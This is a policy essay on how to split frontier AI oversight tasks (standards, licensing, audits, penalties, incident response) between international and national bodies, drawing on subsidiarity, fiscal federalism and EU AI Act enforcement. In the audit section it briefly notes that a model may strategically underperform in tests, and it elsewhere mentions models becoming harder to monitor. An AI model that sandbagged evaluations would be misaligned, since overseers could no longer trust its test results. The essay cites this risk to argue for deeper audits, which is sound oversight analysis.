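# Dividing the Auditing and Licensing of Frontier AI Between International and National Bodies

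## The tasks of oversight and the bodies that could hold them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A developer creates one in a training run, a computation on a large cluster of specialised chips. Engineers measure the run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations a processor performs. Frontier models write software and assist research, but they could also help someone design a pathogen or attack a power grid, and the people harmed may live in a country with no authority over the developer. Governments that want to oversee frontier training must therefore decide whether to assign the task to an international organisation, a regional one such as the European Union, a national regulator, or a body below the national level.

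Oversight of AI involves several tasks that need not all belong to one body, so the choice between national and international control has to be made separately for each. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses civil aviation as an example. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes minimum standards for pilots' licences, but national authorities issue the licences. China recognises a foreign crew member's licence only if it meets the ICAO minimum.

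### Six tasks

Proposals usually divide oversight into three tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written mainly with the United States in mind, lists safety standards, visibility for regulators and compliance. Trager and colleagues, who write about relations between states, list standards, monitoring and enforcement. Dividing oversight into six tasks shows more clearly which body could do each one.

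Setting standards and thresholds comes first, because nobody can check a company against a rule that does not exist. The standard-setter decides what developers must do and which developers the rules cover, often by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rules apply. Trager and colleagues gave 10^24 FLOP as an example. Any such threshold has to be updated as training becomes more efficient. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^24 FLOP model two years later with 10^23 FLOP, which would fall below the threshold. The standard-setter therefore needs permanent technical staff and a quick way to revise the rules.

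A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, such as a large training run. Licensing lets a regulator control an activity in advance, while a regulator that can only issue fines has to wait for a breach. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely, which resembles the approval of a drug for sale, from a licence to develop it. They see a case for the development licence because thieves can steal a model before its release, and because companies use new models internally long before customers see them. They think licensing suits only the riskiest activities, where other kinds of regulation look inadequate.

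Licences and penalties rest on evidence from audits, and gathering that evidence is a separate task from judging it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, most of them American, and divides each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. For civil aircraft, public bodies take a large part in all three steps. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public authority judges only the auditors. The comparison does not measure which arrangement works best, but it does establish that different bodies can carry out different steps in practice. An international inspectorate could gather evidence on an AI developer and leave a national regulator to decide whether the result is good enough or the developer must run more tests.

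Penalties range from publicly naming the offender, through fines, to withdrawing its licence or barring it from the market. Most require legal authority over the company, so Trager and colleagues leave legal penalties to the state with jurisdiction over the developer, even where an international body does the monitoring.

The remaining task is responding to incidents. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that companies should have to report accidents above a certain severity. Someone must then decide quickly whether to halt a system. Aviation again offers an example of how to divide the work. After a Metrojet charter flight from Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in the Sinai desert in 2015, the United Kingdom decided on its own to stop all flights to and from that airport. A senior British aviation safety official told Trager and colleagues that ICAO's role in such cases is to investigate and propose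 improvements.

### What auditors examine

In an audit, someone other than the developer examines whether the developer, its security or its models meet a stated standard. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example how often it produces a working cyberattack when a tester requests one. An evaluation is often part of an audit, but a laboratory can also evaluate a model without a pass mark.

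Writers on the subject use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. Stein and colleagues count exploratory evaluation and monitoring as audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies "evaluation" to companies as well as models, and reserves "frontier AI auditing" for work based on deep access to non-public information. A government that announces it has audited a model may therefore not have assessed it against any standard.

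Stein and colleagues sort audits by what the auditors examine. In a governance audit, auditors work mostly from documents to review how the company identifies risks, what thresholds it has set, who is responsible for what, and what it would do in an emergency. In a security audit, they examine the digital and physical defences that keep outsiders away from the company's software and data. In a model audit, they study the model, from its scores on standard question sets to its effects on the people who use it.

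Model audits also differ in how much access the auditor has. In black-box testing, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, as a customer could. In white-box testing, the auditor also analyses the model's internal workings, such as its numerical parameters and the gradients used to adjust them during training. Grey-box testing lies between the two.

Black-box tests expose fewer secrets, and an auditor with an internet connection can run them from any country. But they miss some risks. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer may keep a dangerous system for internal use, and that a model may strategically perform below its ability. They argue that even a thorough test of the model leaves gaps, because risk also comes from the hardware and from how the company makes decisions. White-box access closes some of those gaps, but the auditor also learns things that a rival company or state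 would like to know. It is therefore hard to decide how deep an audit should go without also deciding who may safely conduct it.

### The possible holders

International organisations can write a single standard and pool scarce expertise, but they seldom have the power to enforce that standard themselves. The International Maritime Organization audits its member states but cannot punish them. States take its findings seriously because other states can detain their ships or refuse them entry to port. Regional bodies vary more. The European Union, unlike most international organisations, makes law that binds its members, and Europe has its own standards institutions.

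A national regulator is a country's public authority with legal power over AI developers. It can have the rights to demand information, inspect sites and impose fines, which the audits and penalties above require. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models, usually without power to license or punish. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-deployment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation still found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. Federations also have a level of government below the national one. An American state, for example, can use its own legislature and courts to act on a company within its borders.

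Private auditors could do much of the examining. Brundage and colleagues favour a market of commercial and non-profit auditors under an "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards. Private bodies can also work across borders. More than forty organisations worldwide certify forests and firms against the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, and a single accreditation body checks the certifiers. But auditors have a reason to be lenient when their clients choose them. Public appointment should help, though Stein and colleagues add that many publicly appointed auditors currently have conflicts of interest too, for instance because they also sell consulting.

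Choosing among these bodies is difficult because the case for international oversight conflicts with the need to protect secrets. Harm from a model can cross borders, and a state may relax its rules to help its own firms, which tempts other states to do the same. Both facts favour common rules and outside checks, but good checks require access to secrets. Trager and colleagues expect that international inspection of the most advanced firms would spread knowledge of how to build their systems, and they cite the belief that states have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, to discover technological secrets. That risk favours auditors who answer to the developer's own government. The usual test for weighing such claims is subsidiarity, the principle that a task belongs to the lowest level of government able to do it adequately. It does not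 settle the question quickly here, because the level of government able to keep a secret may be the wrong one to restrain a national champion.

### Home, host and affected states

Very few states have any frontier AI training for a regulator to inspect. Dror Poleg's data dashboard, with figures to August 2026, attributes nearly all estimated training compute for frontier models to the United States and China. The dashboard covers only the models in a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research institute, not all national activity.

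AI chips are similarly concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. In an earlier Epoch AI count of large computing clusters in May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of total performance and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. The gap between individual sites is wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest.

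The figures for China are the least reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, treats the data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025; its median estimate would be roughly a third of China's total compute. A regulator who relies on declared purchases would miss these chips. National shares of compute also do not translate directly into shares of frontier training because, according to Epoch AI, a large part of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading developers.

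Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* reports that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Under the plan on record in 2025 for a cluster at Abilene, Texas, Oracle would lease the site, Microsoft would lease the cluster from Oracle, and OpenAI would rent it from Microsoft. An auditor who wanted to confirm what ran on those chips would need the cooperation of several companies.

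Those companies and the people the model affects may also be under different governments. The home state is where the developer is based, the host state is where the data centre is, and an affected state is one where the model affects people. Epoch AI listed Stargate UAE in 2025 as a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, on a campus that the Emirati company G42 would build and operate with American partners. The United States would be the home state and the United Arab Emirates the host. If a criminal used a model from that cluster to attack hospitals in Kenya, Kenya would be an affected state, but it would have no developer to fine or data centre to enter.

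The home state has jurisdiction over the company's managers, staff and records, which a governance audit examines. The host state has jurisdiction over the building, the chips and the power supply. It can inspect physical security, and it could forbid data-centre operators to sell computing time to an unlicensed developer. Trager and colleagues propose making this a condition of the operators' own licences. An affected state can run black-box tests on any model that its residents can use, and it can bar the product from its market. A ban matters to a developer only if the market is large or many states act together, and many affected states would need help to run the tests.

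Home, host and affected states also have different interests. A home state wants its firms to lead and their secrets to stay in the country. A host state wants investment and may offer light rules to get it. Regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to the state with the weakest rules or enforcement, depends on such offers. Affected states want safety, and most also want access to the technology. For now, the home state is usually also the host state, because American developers have most of their computing capacity in the United States. How long this lasts depends on whether companies build the very large clusters they had planned by 2025 in the Gulf, India, France and South Korea, and on who trains models there.

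### From national regulators to a world authority

The six tasks can be divided among the possible holders in many ways. The table sets out five designs, in order of how much the international body does. In most of them, either the body that audits or the body that licenses also judges the findings. National bodies largely handle the response to incidents in every design but the last.

| Division | Sets standards | Grants licences | Audits developers | Imposes penalties |
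|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulators alone | Each state | Each state | Each state, or private auditors under it | Each state |
| Common standards | International body | Each state | Each state, or private auditors under it | Each state |
| Jurisdictional certification | International body | Each state | Each state; the international body audits the state | Each state; other states can restrict trade |
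| International monitoring on request | International body | Each state | International body, for states that ask | The state that asked |
| One licensing authority | International body | International body | International body | International body by withdrawing the licence; states for anything more |

Trager and colleagues combine the third and fourth rows. They propose an international organisation that would certify states and their regulators, and would examine firms directly only for governments that wanted the service. The last row has fewer detailed designs. Ho and colleagues come close to it when they list auditing and licensing among the functions an international body might perform, but the organisation they sketch would set standards, help states apply them and only possibly monitor compliance. Even a full licensing authority would need states to act on violations. The IAEA has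 its own inspectors, and when they find a violation it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, whose members decide what to do.

A real arrangement could also combine rows by assigning different types of audit to different bodies. For example, an international body might run black-box tests on every frontier model, while only the home state ran white-box tests and the host state inspected the data centre.

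## The test for choosing the level

European Union law defines subsidiarity in detail. The member states share many powers with common institutions and often disagree about who should use them. Economists have a similar theorem about when local governments serve people better than a central one. Lawyers and economists both prefer the lower level of government unless certain conditions are met. Some tasks in overseeing frontier AI meet those conditions much more clearly than others.

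### Subsidiarity in European law

Article 5 of the consolidated Treaty on European Union (European Union, 2020) sets out three principles. Under conferral, the Union has only the powers that its member states have given it by treaty. Under subsidiarity, in Article 5(3), the Union may use the powers it shares with the member states only if they cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves, "either at central level or at regional and local level", and the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. Under proportionality, in Article 5(4), the content and form of the Union's action may not go further than the treaties' objectives require.

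*The principle of subsidiarity*, an official European Parliament guide, calls the two halves of the Article 5(3) test "necessity" and "added value". A proposal must pass both. Poor work by national inspectors of AI developers would show necessity, but an international inspectorate would add value only if it could enter a developer's building and understand what it found there. If national inspectors already did adequate work, the test would leave the task with them even if an international team would be slightly better. Proportionality is a further restraint, because it would give states no reason to create a common inspectorate if a common inspection manual solved the problem.

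The European Union's *Protocol on the application of the principles of subsidiarity and proportionality* (2016) requires the European Commission, which proposes most EU laws, to justify each draft in a detailed statement with qualitative and, where possible, quantitative indicators. Any chamber of a national parliament then has eight weeks to object in a reasoned opinion. Each parliament has two votes, one for each chamber if it has two. Under what is known as the yellow card, if the objections reach a third of all votes, the Commission must review the draft, though it can keep the draft if it gives reasons.

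The orange card is stronger. It requires objections from a simple majority of the votes and applies only under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. If the Commission still keeps its proposal, the European Parliament can reject it by a majority of votes cast, or the Council, which represents the national governments, can reject it by a vote of 55% of its members. Member states can also challenge a finished law before the Court of Justice.

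These checks have rarely stopped a proposal or a law. According to the European Parliament, national parliaments have used the yellow card three times and have never used the orange card. In 2012, 12 of 40 chambers objected to a proposal on rights to collective action, and the Commission withdrew it while denying that the proposal breached subsidiarity. The Commission kept the other two proposals, one for a European Public Prosecutor's Office and one on workers posted to other member states, although 14 chambers from 11 countries had objected to each. A 2021 working paper for the Parliament found that the Court had never struck down a measure for breaching subsidiarity. The Court gives legislators wide discretion and asks whether they were entitled to conclude, from a detailed statement, that the Union would do better. No national parliament brought a subsidiarity case until August 2024,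 when the French National Assembly challenged a regulation on asylum and migration.

The Commission may be avoiding proposals that would fail, or the test may be so loose that almost anything passes. The dispute over posted workers gives some support to the second explanation, because the Commission argued that posting workers abroad is transnational by definition. A supporter of a world regulator could argue the same about frontier AI, and if that argument were accepted, every task would move to the international level at once. According to the Committee of the Regions' *Subsidiarity*, a history of the principle, the earlier provisions in the Maastricht and Amsterdam treaties also failed to yield the expected results. Subsidiarity is a restraint only if someone applies it to each task separately and demands evidence each time.

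### The decentralisation theorem

The economist Wallace Oates set out the decentralisation theorem in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). He compared local governments that each provide a public service at the level their own residents want with a central government that provides the same level everywhere. If the service has no effects outside the locality and central provision is no cheaper, local provision is at least as good overall, and it is better when people in different places want different levels of the service.

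Suppose two countries regulate how strictly a chatbot must avoid insulting religious figures. People in one country want a strictness of 2 on some scale, and people in the other want 6. Each country's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and what its people want. If each country sets its own rule, there is no loss. A common rule of 4, the best compromise, causes a loss of 4 in each country and 8 in total. A common minimum of 4 would halve the total loss to 4, because the second country would still choose 6.

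More generally, let each country gain b(q) − c(q) from a rule of strictness q, where b is the benefit to its residents and c is the cost. Each country chooses the q that gives it the largest net gain. A uniform rule cannot give any country more than its own best choice does, so it cannot produce a larger total either. The two conditions keep the proof short: b depends only on the country's own rule, which excludes effects from abroad, and c is the same for a local and a central provider, which excludes savings from centralization.

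Frontier training does not meet the first condition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, a small number of models, mostly American or Chinese, affect billions of users. Hospitals and banks in many countries may run on the same model, so a flaw in it can cause failures in all of them at once. Development also crosses borders, so one government may see only part of the process it is supposed to regulate. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives both cross-border development and AI's effects on people abroad as reasons for international rules.

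A model can also benefit people abroad. A home regulator that refuses a licence denies the model to foreign patients or students as well, and it has as little reason to count their loss as to count foreign harm. Cross-border effects can therefore make national decisions too strict or too lenient. Safety is the more common worry because a single accident could do great damage, but a world regulator that counted everyone's interests would sometimes be more permissive than the home state.

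The condition about costs also fails, at least for the gravest risks. Whether a model can help someone build a pathogen doesn't depend on the country, so one good test could serve every state, and states could save money by pooling audits. But some harms depend on language and place. Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) warns that test sets from Western countries may miss hateful speech in many developing countries, where speakers use coded words. Tools for detecting AI-generated media also work less well on poor-quality recordings and across diverse languages. For harms like these, Oates's case for local provision is still strong, and the savings from a single international test would not justify the harms it missed.

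### A safeguard that mostly protects foreigners

Cross-border harm can lead a national regulator to reject a safeguard that would benefit the world overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard on a frontier model costs the developer's home state 40, in testing and lost business, and prevents expected harm of 100 worldwide, for a net gain of 60. If 80% of the harm would fall abroad, a regulator that answers only to its own citizens counts a benefit of 20 against the cost of 40 and doesn't require the safeguard. If 30% would fall abroad, it counts a benefit of 70 and requires it.

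Let B be the harm a safeguard prevents, C its cost and s the share of the harm that would fall abroad. The world gains whenever B is greater than C, but the national regulator acts only if (1 − s)B is greater than C. It therefore rejects a worthwhile safeguard whenever s is above 1 − C/B. With a cost of 40 and a benefit of 100, that limit is 60%. If the safeguard cost only 5, the regulator would adopt it even with 90% of the harm abroad, because the domestic benefit would still be 10. National regulators can thus be expected to require inexpensive precautions without outside pressure, but they are more likely to reject worthwhile ones that are costly, such as a long delay to a release.

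The affected states could try to solve the problem without a higher authority by paying the home state to adopt the safeguard. In the 80% case, the home state would lose 20 by adopting it and the others would gain 80, so any payment between those amounts leaves both sides better off. But if forty affected states each expected to gain 2, none would pay 20 alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. A home state might also learn to threaten lax regulation to collect the money.

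Market access may work better, because if refusing the safeguard would cost the home state more than 20 in lost sales abroad, it would adopt the safeguard out of self-interest. This requires either one very large market or many smaller ones whose governments agree on which safeguards to demand. Such international cooperation can change a national decision without taking it away from the national regulator.

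The example is much simpler than real oversight, because nobody knows B or s precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current methods for assessing what models can do as unreliable, and finds that test scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. If the home regulator honestly estimated the harm at 35 instead of 100, it would be right to refuse a safeguard that costs 40, even if it cared about foreigners as much as about its own citizens. Other states would see only the refusal, and unless they could examine the evidence themselves, they could not tell whether the regulator had ignored them or had judged the risk to be small. This uncertainty makes the case for sharing audit evidence stronger than the case for transferring the decision.

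### Four factors and nine policy areas

Cross-border harm is one of several reasons to act internationally. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) uses four factors that give states an incentive to cooperate: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability. An externality is an effect on people who have no part in the decision, as in the example above.

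Regulatory arbitrage can weaken a state's rules even when a firm only threatens to move. Lancieri's *AI regulation* treats countries and companies as strategic players that use regulation to protect their interests. Oates's theorem leaves out this strategic behaviour because it assumes each local government gives residents what they want. When firms can leave, a government may choose weaker rules than its residents would like because it expects its neighbours to do the same.

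Uneven capacity means that some states lack the staff, money or equipment to regulate well. Interoperability is the ability to use one state's rules and findings in another. *Position* (2026), a paper on technical standards for AI, points out that without interoperability, the same system can count as low risk in one country and high risk in another, and its developer has to repeat the assessments. Users may also lose access to powerful AI, according to Ho and colleagues, because developers may be unwilling to export it to countries with inconsistent or unsuitable rules.

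Dennis and colleagues applied the four factors to nine policy areas in the governance of data, compute and models. They found strong benefits from international action in five of them:

- oversight of compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power
- content provenance, which means records of where an image, text or recording came from
- model evaluations
- incident monitoring
- risk management protocols

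The benefits were lower or mixed in the other four areas: data privacy, data provenance (records of where training data came from), chip distribution and bias mitigation. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the partner organisations, concludes that these four should stay national or need less international action.

Most of these results fit the theory. Privacy and bias depend heavily on local law and expectations, as the chatbot rule did, while a dangerous capability is the same everywhere. The result for chip distribution is more surprising, because chips cross borders all the time. Perhaps the few states that control the supply gain more from using it against rivals than from sharing control. If so, the mixed result reflects what states want and has little to do with how much the world would gain from shared control.

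The framework helps decide where to begin, but it leaves two gaps for dividing up the oversight of developers. First, its nine areas don't include licensing or punishment, the tasks in which a government exercises the most power over a company. Second, a strong result for "model evaluations" could support a common method, a shared pool of testers or a single international laboratory, which are very different arrangements.

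The factors are also reasons in favour of international regulation, so its drawbacks need separate attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the same four problems, but weighs them against the loss of national sovereignty, slow negotiations and fewer chances to experiment with different rules. The last drawback is easy to underrate. Nobody yet knows which rules for frontier AI work, and a single world standard would make it harder to find out by comparing countries.

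### The factors applied to the tasks of oversight

The table rates each of the six oversight tasks on the four factors. The ratings are judgements based on the arguments above, since Dennis and colleagues scored policy areas, not these tasks. "Strong" means the factor gives a strong reason to move the task to the international level. The last column gives the main reason to keep the task at a lower level.

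| Task | Cross-border externalities | Regulatory arbitrage | Uneven capacity | Interoperability | Main reason for a lower level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards and thresholds | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Treaty bodies may revise rules too slowly |
| Granting licences | Strong | Strong | Weak | Moderate | The home state already has legal power over the developer |
| Gathering audit evidence | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Foreign inspectors may learn secrets |
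| Judging the evidence | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Countries accept different levels of risk |
| Imposing penalties | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | States have the courts and the police |
| Responding to incidents | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Someone on the spot must act within hours |

Setting standards is the only task that all four factors support assigning to an international body. Common standards also take the least authority from states, because each state can go on licensing and punishing its own firms. But a body that needs every member's consent for each new threshold would be too slow to keep up.

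For licences, the factors conflict because the states with the most capacity also have the strongest reason to be lenient. The United States and China can hire capable staff, so lack of capacity is a weak reason to take licensing away from them. But the home state gains the most from its developers' success and can disregard much of the harm. Affected states have strong reason to be strict but often lack the capacity. An international body would ideally combine the affected states' incentive to be strict with the home state's capacity, but it could easily end up with neither.

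Interoperability can also make arbitrage worse. If states agree to accept one another's licences, a developer needs only one. This saves repeated work, but it gives every developer a reason to apply in the state with the easiest test. Mutual acceptance is therefore safe only if someone enforces a common minimum standard. States avoid the problem if they agree on the minimum before they agree on acceptance, but developers will press for the opposite order because they gain from acceptance immediately.

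Some interoperability needs no transfer of power. *Position* proposes a machine-readable label, like the nutrition label on food, that lists an AI system's bias, energy use and data sources in a common format. Each regulator could read the same label and still reach its own decision. The label's measures would do little for frontier risks such as cyberattacks, but a common format for evaluation results could work the same way.

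Audit evidence is the hardest case because the four factors do not include secrecy. They give good reasons to gather evidence internationally, since affected states lack capacity and one set of results could serve them all. But audits can expose secrets, and a fifth factor covering this risk would strongly favour the home state for white-box audits and hardly matter for black-box audits. The test therefore needs to be applied to each type of audit separately.

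Responsibility for penalties and incidents divides in a similar way. An international body with no courts of its own could recommend a fine or publish a finding, while a state enforced the penalty. States gain from reporting incidents to a common body in a common format, since a failure in one country is a warning to the rest. Shutdown powers have to lie with a government that can reach the data centre or the company quickly.

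### Problems with the test

People often shorten subsidiarity to the rule that the lowest "competent" authority should act. "Competent" can mean having the legal power to act or being able to do the job well, and in frontier AI a body often has one without the other. An AI safety institute may have excellent testers but no power to demand access to a model, while a national ministry may have full legal power over its market but no staff who can interpret an evaluation. The ministry should act if "competent" refers to legal power, and the institute should act if it refers to ability.

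The European treaty avoids confusing legal power with ability. Article 5(2) uses "competences" for legal powers, and Article 5(3) sets a separate test of whether the states can "sufficiently" achieve the aim. Anyone who applies the test to AI should also consider the two separately, because a statute or treaty can supply missing legal power in a day once there is the political will, while building ability takes money, staff and time.

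A regulator must also be willing to act, which neither meaning of "competent" covers. The regulator in the invented example had legal power and calculated correctly, but declined because its own citizens would have received too little of the benefit. An aid programme that trained its staff would improve its figures but not change its decision. Under Article 5(3), one could still say that such a state cannot "sufficiently achieve" the aim of preventing worldwide harm, but few governments would accept that description of themselves.

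In the European Union, the institutions that want to act apply the test first, national parliaments can object, and the Court has the last word. Critics consider this arrangement biased towards the centre. The 2021 working paper for the European Parliament proposed an independent chamber of the presidents of national constitutional courts. There is no comparable court or legislature at the world level. Each state decides whether to hand over a power, so the home state of a frontier developer judges whether its own regulator is good enough. The bias there is towards the national level instead.

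States could reduce that bias by applying the test when they negotiate the treaty and recording the result for each task. A government is more likely to agree to a fair division before it knows which of its companies an audit will embarrass. States could also borrow from European procedure. The duty to justify each transfer with a detailed statement would be useful at any level. The yellow card would be less useful because it protects lower levels from an overactive centre, whereas affected states fear that the home state will do too little. A closer model is the "green card" that the European Parliament suggested in 2024, which would let at least a third of national parliaments request a legislative proposal. A global version might let a group of affected states request an international examination of a model. None of these devices would bind a powerful home state that stayed out of the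 treaty.

If a state lacks the capacity to audit the models its people use, an international body could either do the work for it or help it learn. The phrase "cannot be sufficiently achieved" does not specify whether to judge the state as it is now or as it could be after five years of help. A strong believer in subsidiarity would choose help, and proportionality supports that choice, since training and money intrude less than taking over the state's audits. Local staff would also notice harms that foreign testers miss, such as the coded insults in Partnership on AI's example. The case for having the international body do the audits is that new models appear every few months, few people can test them well, and spreading those people over a hundred small teams would be wasteful.

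The two policies can be combined if the time limits are clear. An international body could test for the gravest dangers now and train national staff to handle the rest, under rules that specify when a task moves to national bodies and when it returns. Building national capacity is the better long-term answer wherever the harm is local. A state gains little by repeating the few tests that give the same result in every country, but it needs enough skill to understand the results and know when to distrust them.

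Finally, many arrangements lie between the national and international levels, though the test can suggest that a task must go to one or the other. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) treats centralisation as a spectrum, with world trade, largely under the World Trade Organization, near the centralised end and environmental agreements much closer to the other. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, oppose consolidation and argue that only networks of separate bodies can keep up with the pace of AI development. Networks suit problems of capacity and interoperability, where every member gains from sharing tests and formats, but they are a poor fit for the home state that counts 20 of the 100. That state would attend the meetings and share its methods but still decline the safeguard, unless the other members were ready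 to shut its products out of their markets.

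## How the European Union and the United States divide oversight now

The European Union is one of the few markets large enough to influence a developer's home state by threatening to exclude the developer's products, and it has had the legal power to exclude them since 2 August 2026. In the United States, where most frontier developers are based, a few state governments have passed binding rules, while much of the government's skill in testing models is in a small federal office. Neither the Union nor the United States requires a licence before training, so a company in France or California can start even a record-breaking training run without any authority's permission.

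### Models and systems in the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets different oversight for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Mistral Large 3 from France, can do many kinds of work and be built into many products. An AI system is the product itself, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Under Article 88, the European Commission alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, supervise most AI systems. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls this a hybrid model and cites researchers who think its decentralised part still dominates and could lead to uneven enforcement.

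The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, must also evaluate the models and address large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

The national authorities that oversee AI systems can demand a provider's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose fines, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Some high-risk systems will also need an assessment by an independent "notified body", approved by a national authority, before they go on sale. This is the closest the Act comes to a licence, but it applies to a product and does not affect model training. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that the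 Union adopted in 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including this requirement, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

The same company often makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Article 75 originally gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over such products. The Omnibus made those powers exclusive and extended them to AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the current rule also covers products from another company in the model provider's group. The AI Office therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the model behind it. If a Spanish company used an OpenAI model to build a tool for sorting hospital patients, the Spanish authority would supervise the tool.

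A national authority examining a high-risk system may find that the fault lies in the underlying model, which it has no power to investigate. Under Article 75(3), if it cannot finish its examination because it lacks information about the model, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office can require the provider to supply the information. Article 88(2) more broadly lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers where their own work requires it. The Scientific Panel of independent experts can also alert the Commission, and companies that build on the model can complain to it. In every case, the Commission decides whether to act against the model provider.

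The European Union had already divided oversight differently for data protection. National authorities enforce those rules and cooperate on cross-border cases, which are led by the authority in the country where the company has its main European base. For many large American companies that country is Ireland, so the Irish regulator has been in charge of a large share of the most important cases. The AI Act avoids giving any single member state such a role by making the Commission responsible for overseeing AI models.

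The Commission also argued that central supervision would need fewer people. In a presentation to member states (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2025), it estimated that the AI Office would need 53 more full-time posts for the systems it would take over, 15 of them filled from existing staff, while national authorities would need 117 posts in total to do the same work. The Commission was defending its own proposal, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But it is plausible that central supervision would need fewer people, because 117 posts is little more than four per member state, and each small team would have to learn about the same few products.

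In the presentation, the Commission also answered a question about whether the AI Office was independent enough. It said that the Office would remain part of the Commission and that the independence requirements for national authorities did not apply to it. The Omnibus thus moved work from authorities with a legal duty of independence to an office under commissioners who also negotiate with Washington over trade.

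### Late national authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of public documents, 21 of the 27 had not submitted an implementing law by 23 July 2025, and 13 had announced no authorities. The other 14 were not all ready either. Germany's plan in the survey was an unofficial draft from before the 2025 election, and Bulgaria's came from a minor party in parliament.

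Progress was slow after the deadline too. Each state must give the public and other authorities a single point of contact, but in March 2026 Marcelin found only eight on the European Commission's list. The number had not changed by April, eight months after the deadline, so a company or citizen in most of the Union could not use the list to find the responsible authority. The April list marked the contacts for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting final adoption and had no entry for France or Germany. It probably understates what states had done, since Denmark and Finland were also missing although both had published official plans by July 2025.

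*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* gives three reasons for the delays. French administrative bodies reportedly could not agree on how to divide powers, Luxembourg's parliament was still considering its law when the deadline passed, and early elections slowed the work in Germany. A shortage of AI experts is not among the reasons, but expertise may become the next problem because most states gave the work to existing bodies with very different backgrounds. Latvia's contact point is its consumer protection centre, Italy's is its cybersecurity agency and Lithuania's is its communications regulator.

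The delays have probably done less harm than one might expect from the numbers, because the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which would have given the national authorities most of their work. The delays still left some states badly prepared for August 2026, when national authorities were due to start enforcing the bans on certain practices and the new duty to label deepfakes.

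### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and restrict access to a model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

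The AI Office used these powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients but reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office.

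In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the Union and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

If a provider's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and then order changes or impose a fine. By early December 2026, the only publicly known steps against model providers were requests for information. Four months is too short to call the Commission timid, since it needs evidence that would survive a court challenge. But while the Office has asked questions quickly, it has yet to show that it can check the answers. Three civil society groups, supported by researchers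 and members of the European Parliament, make a similar complaint in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They point out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the Union to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

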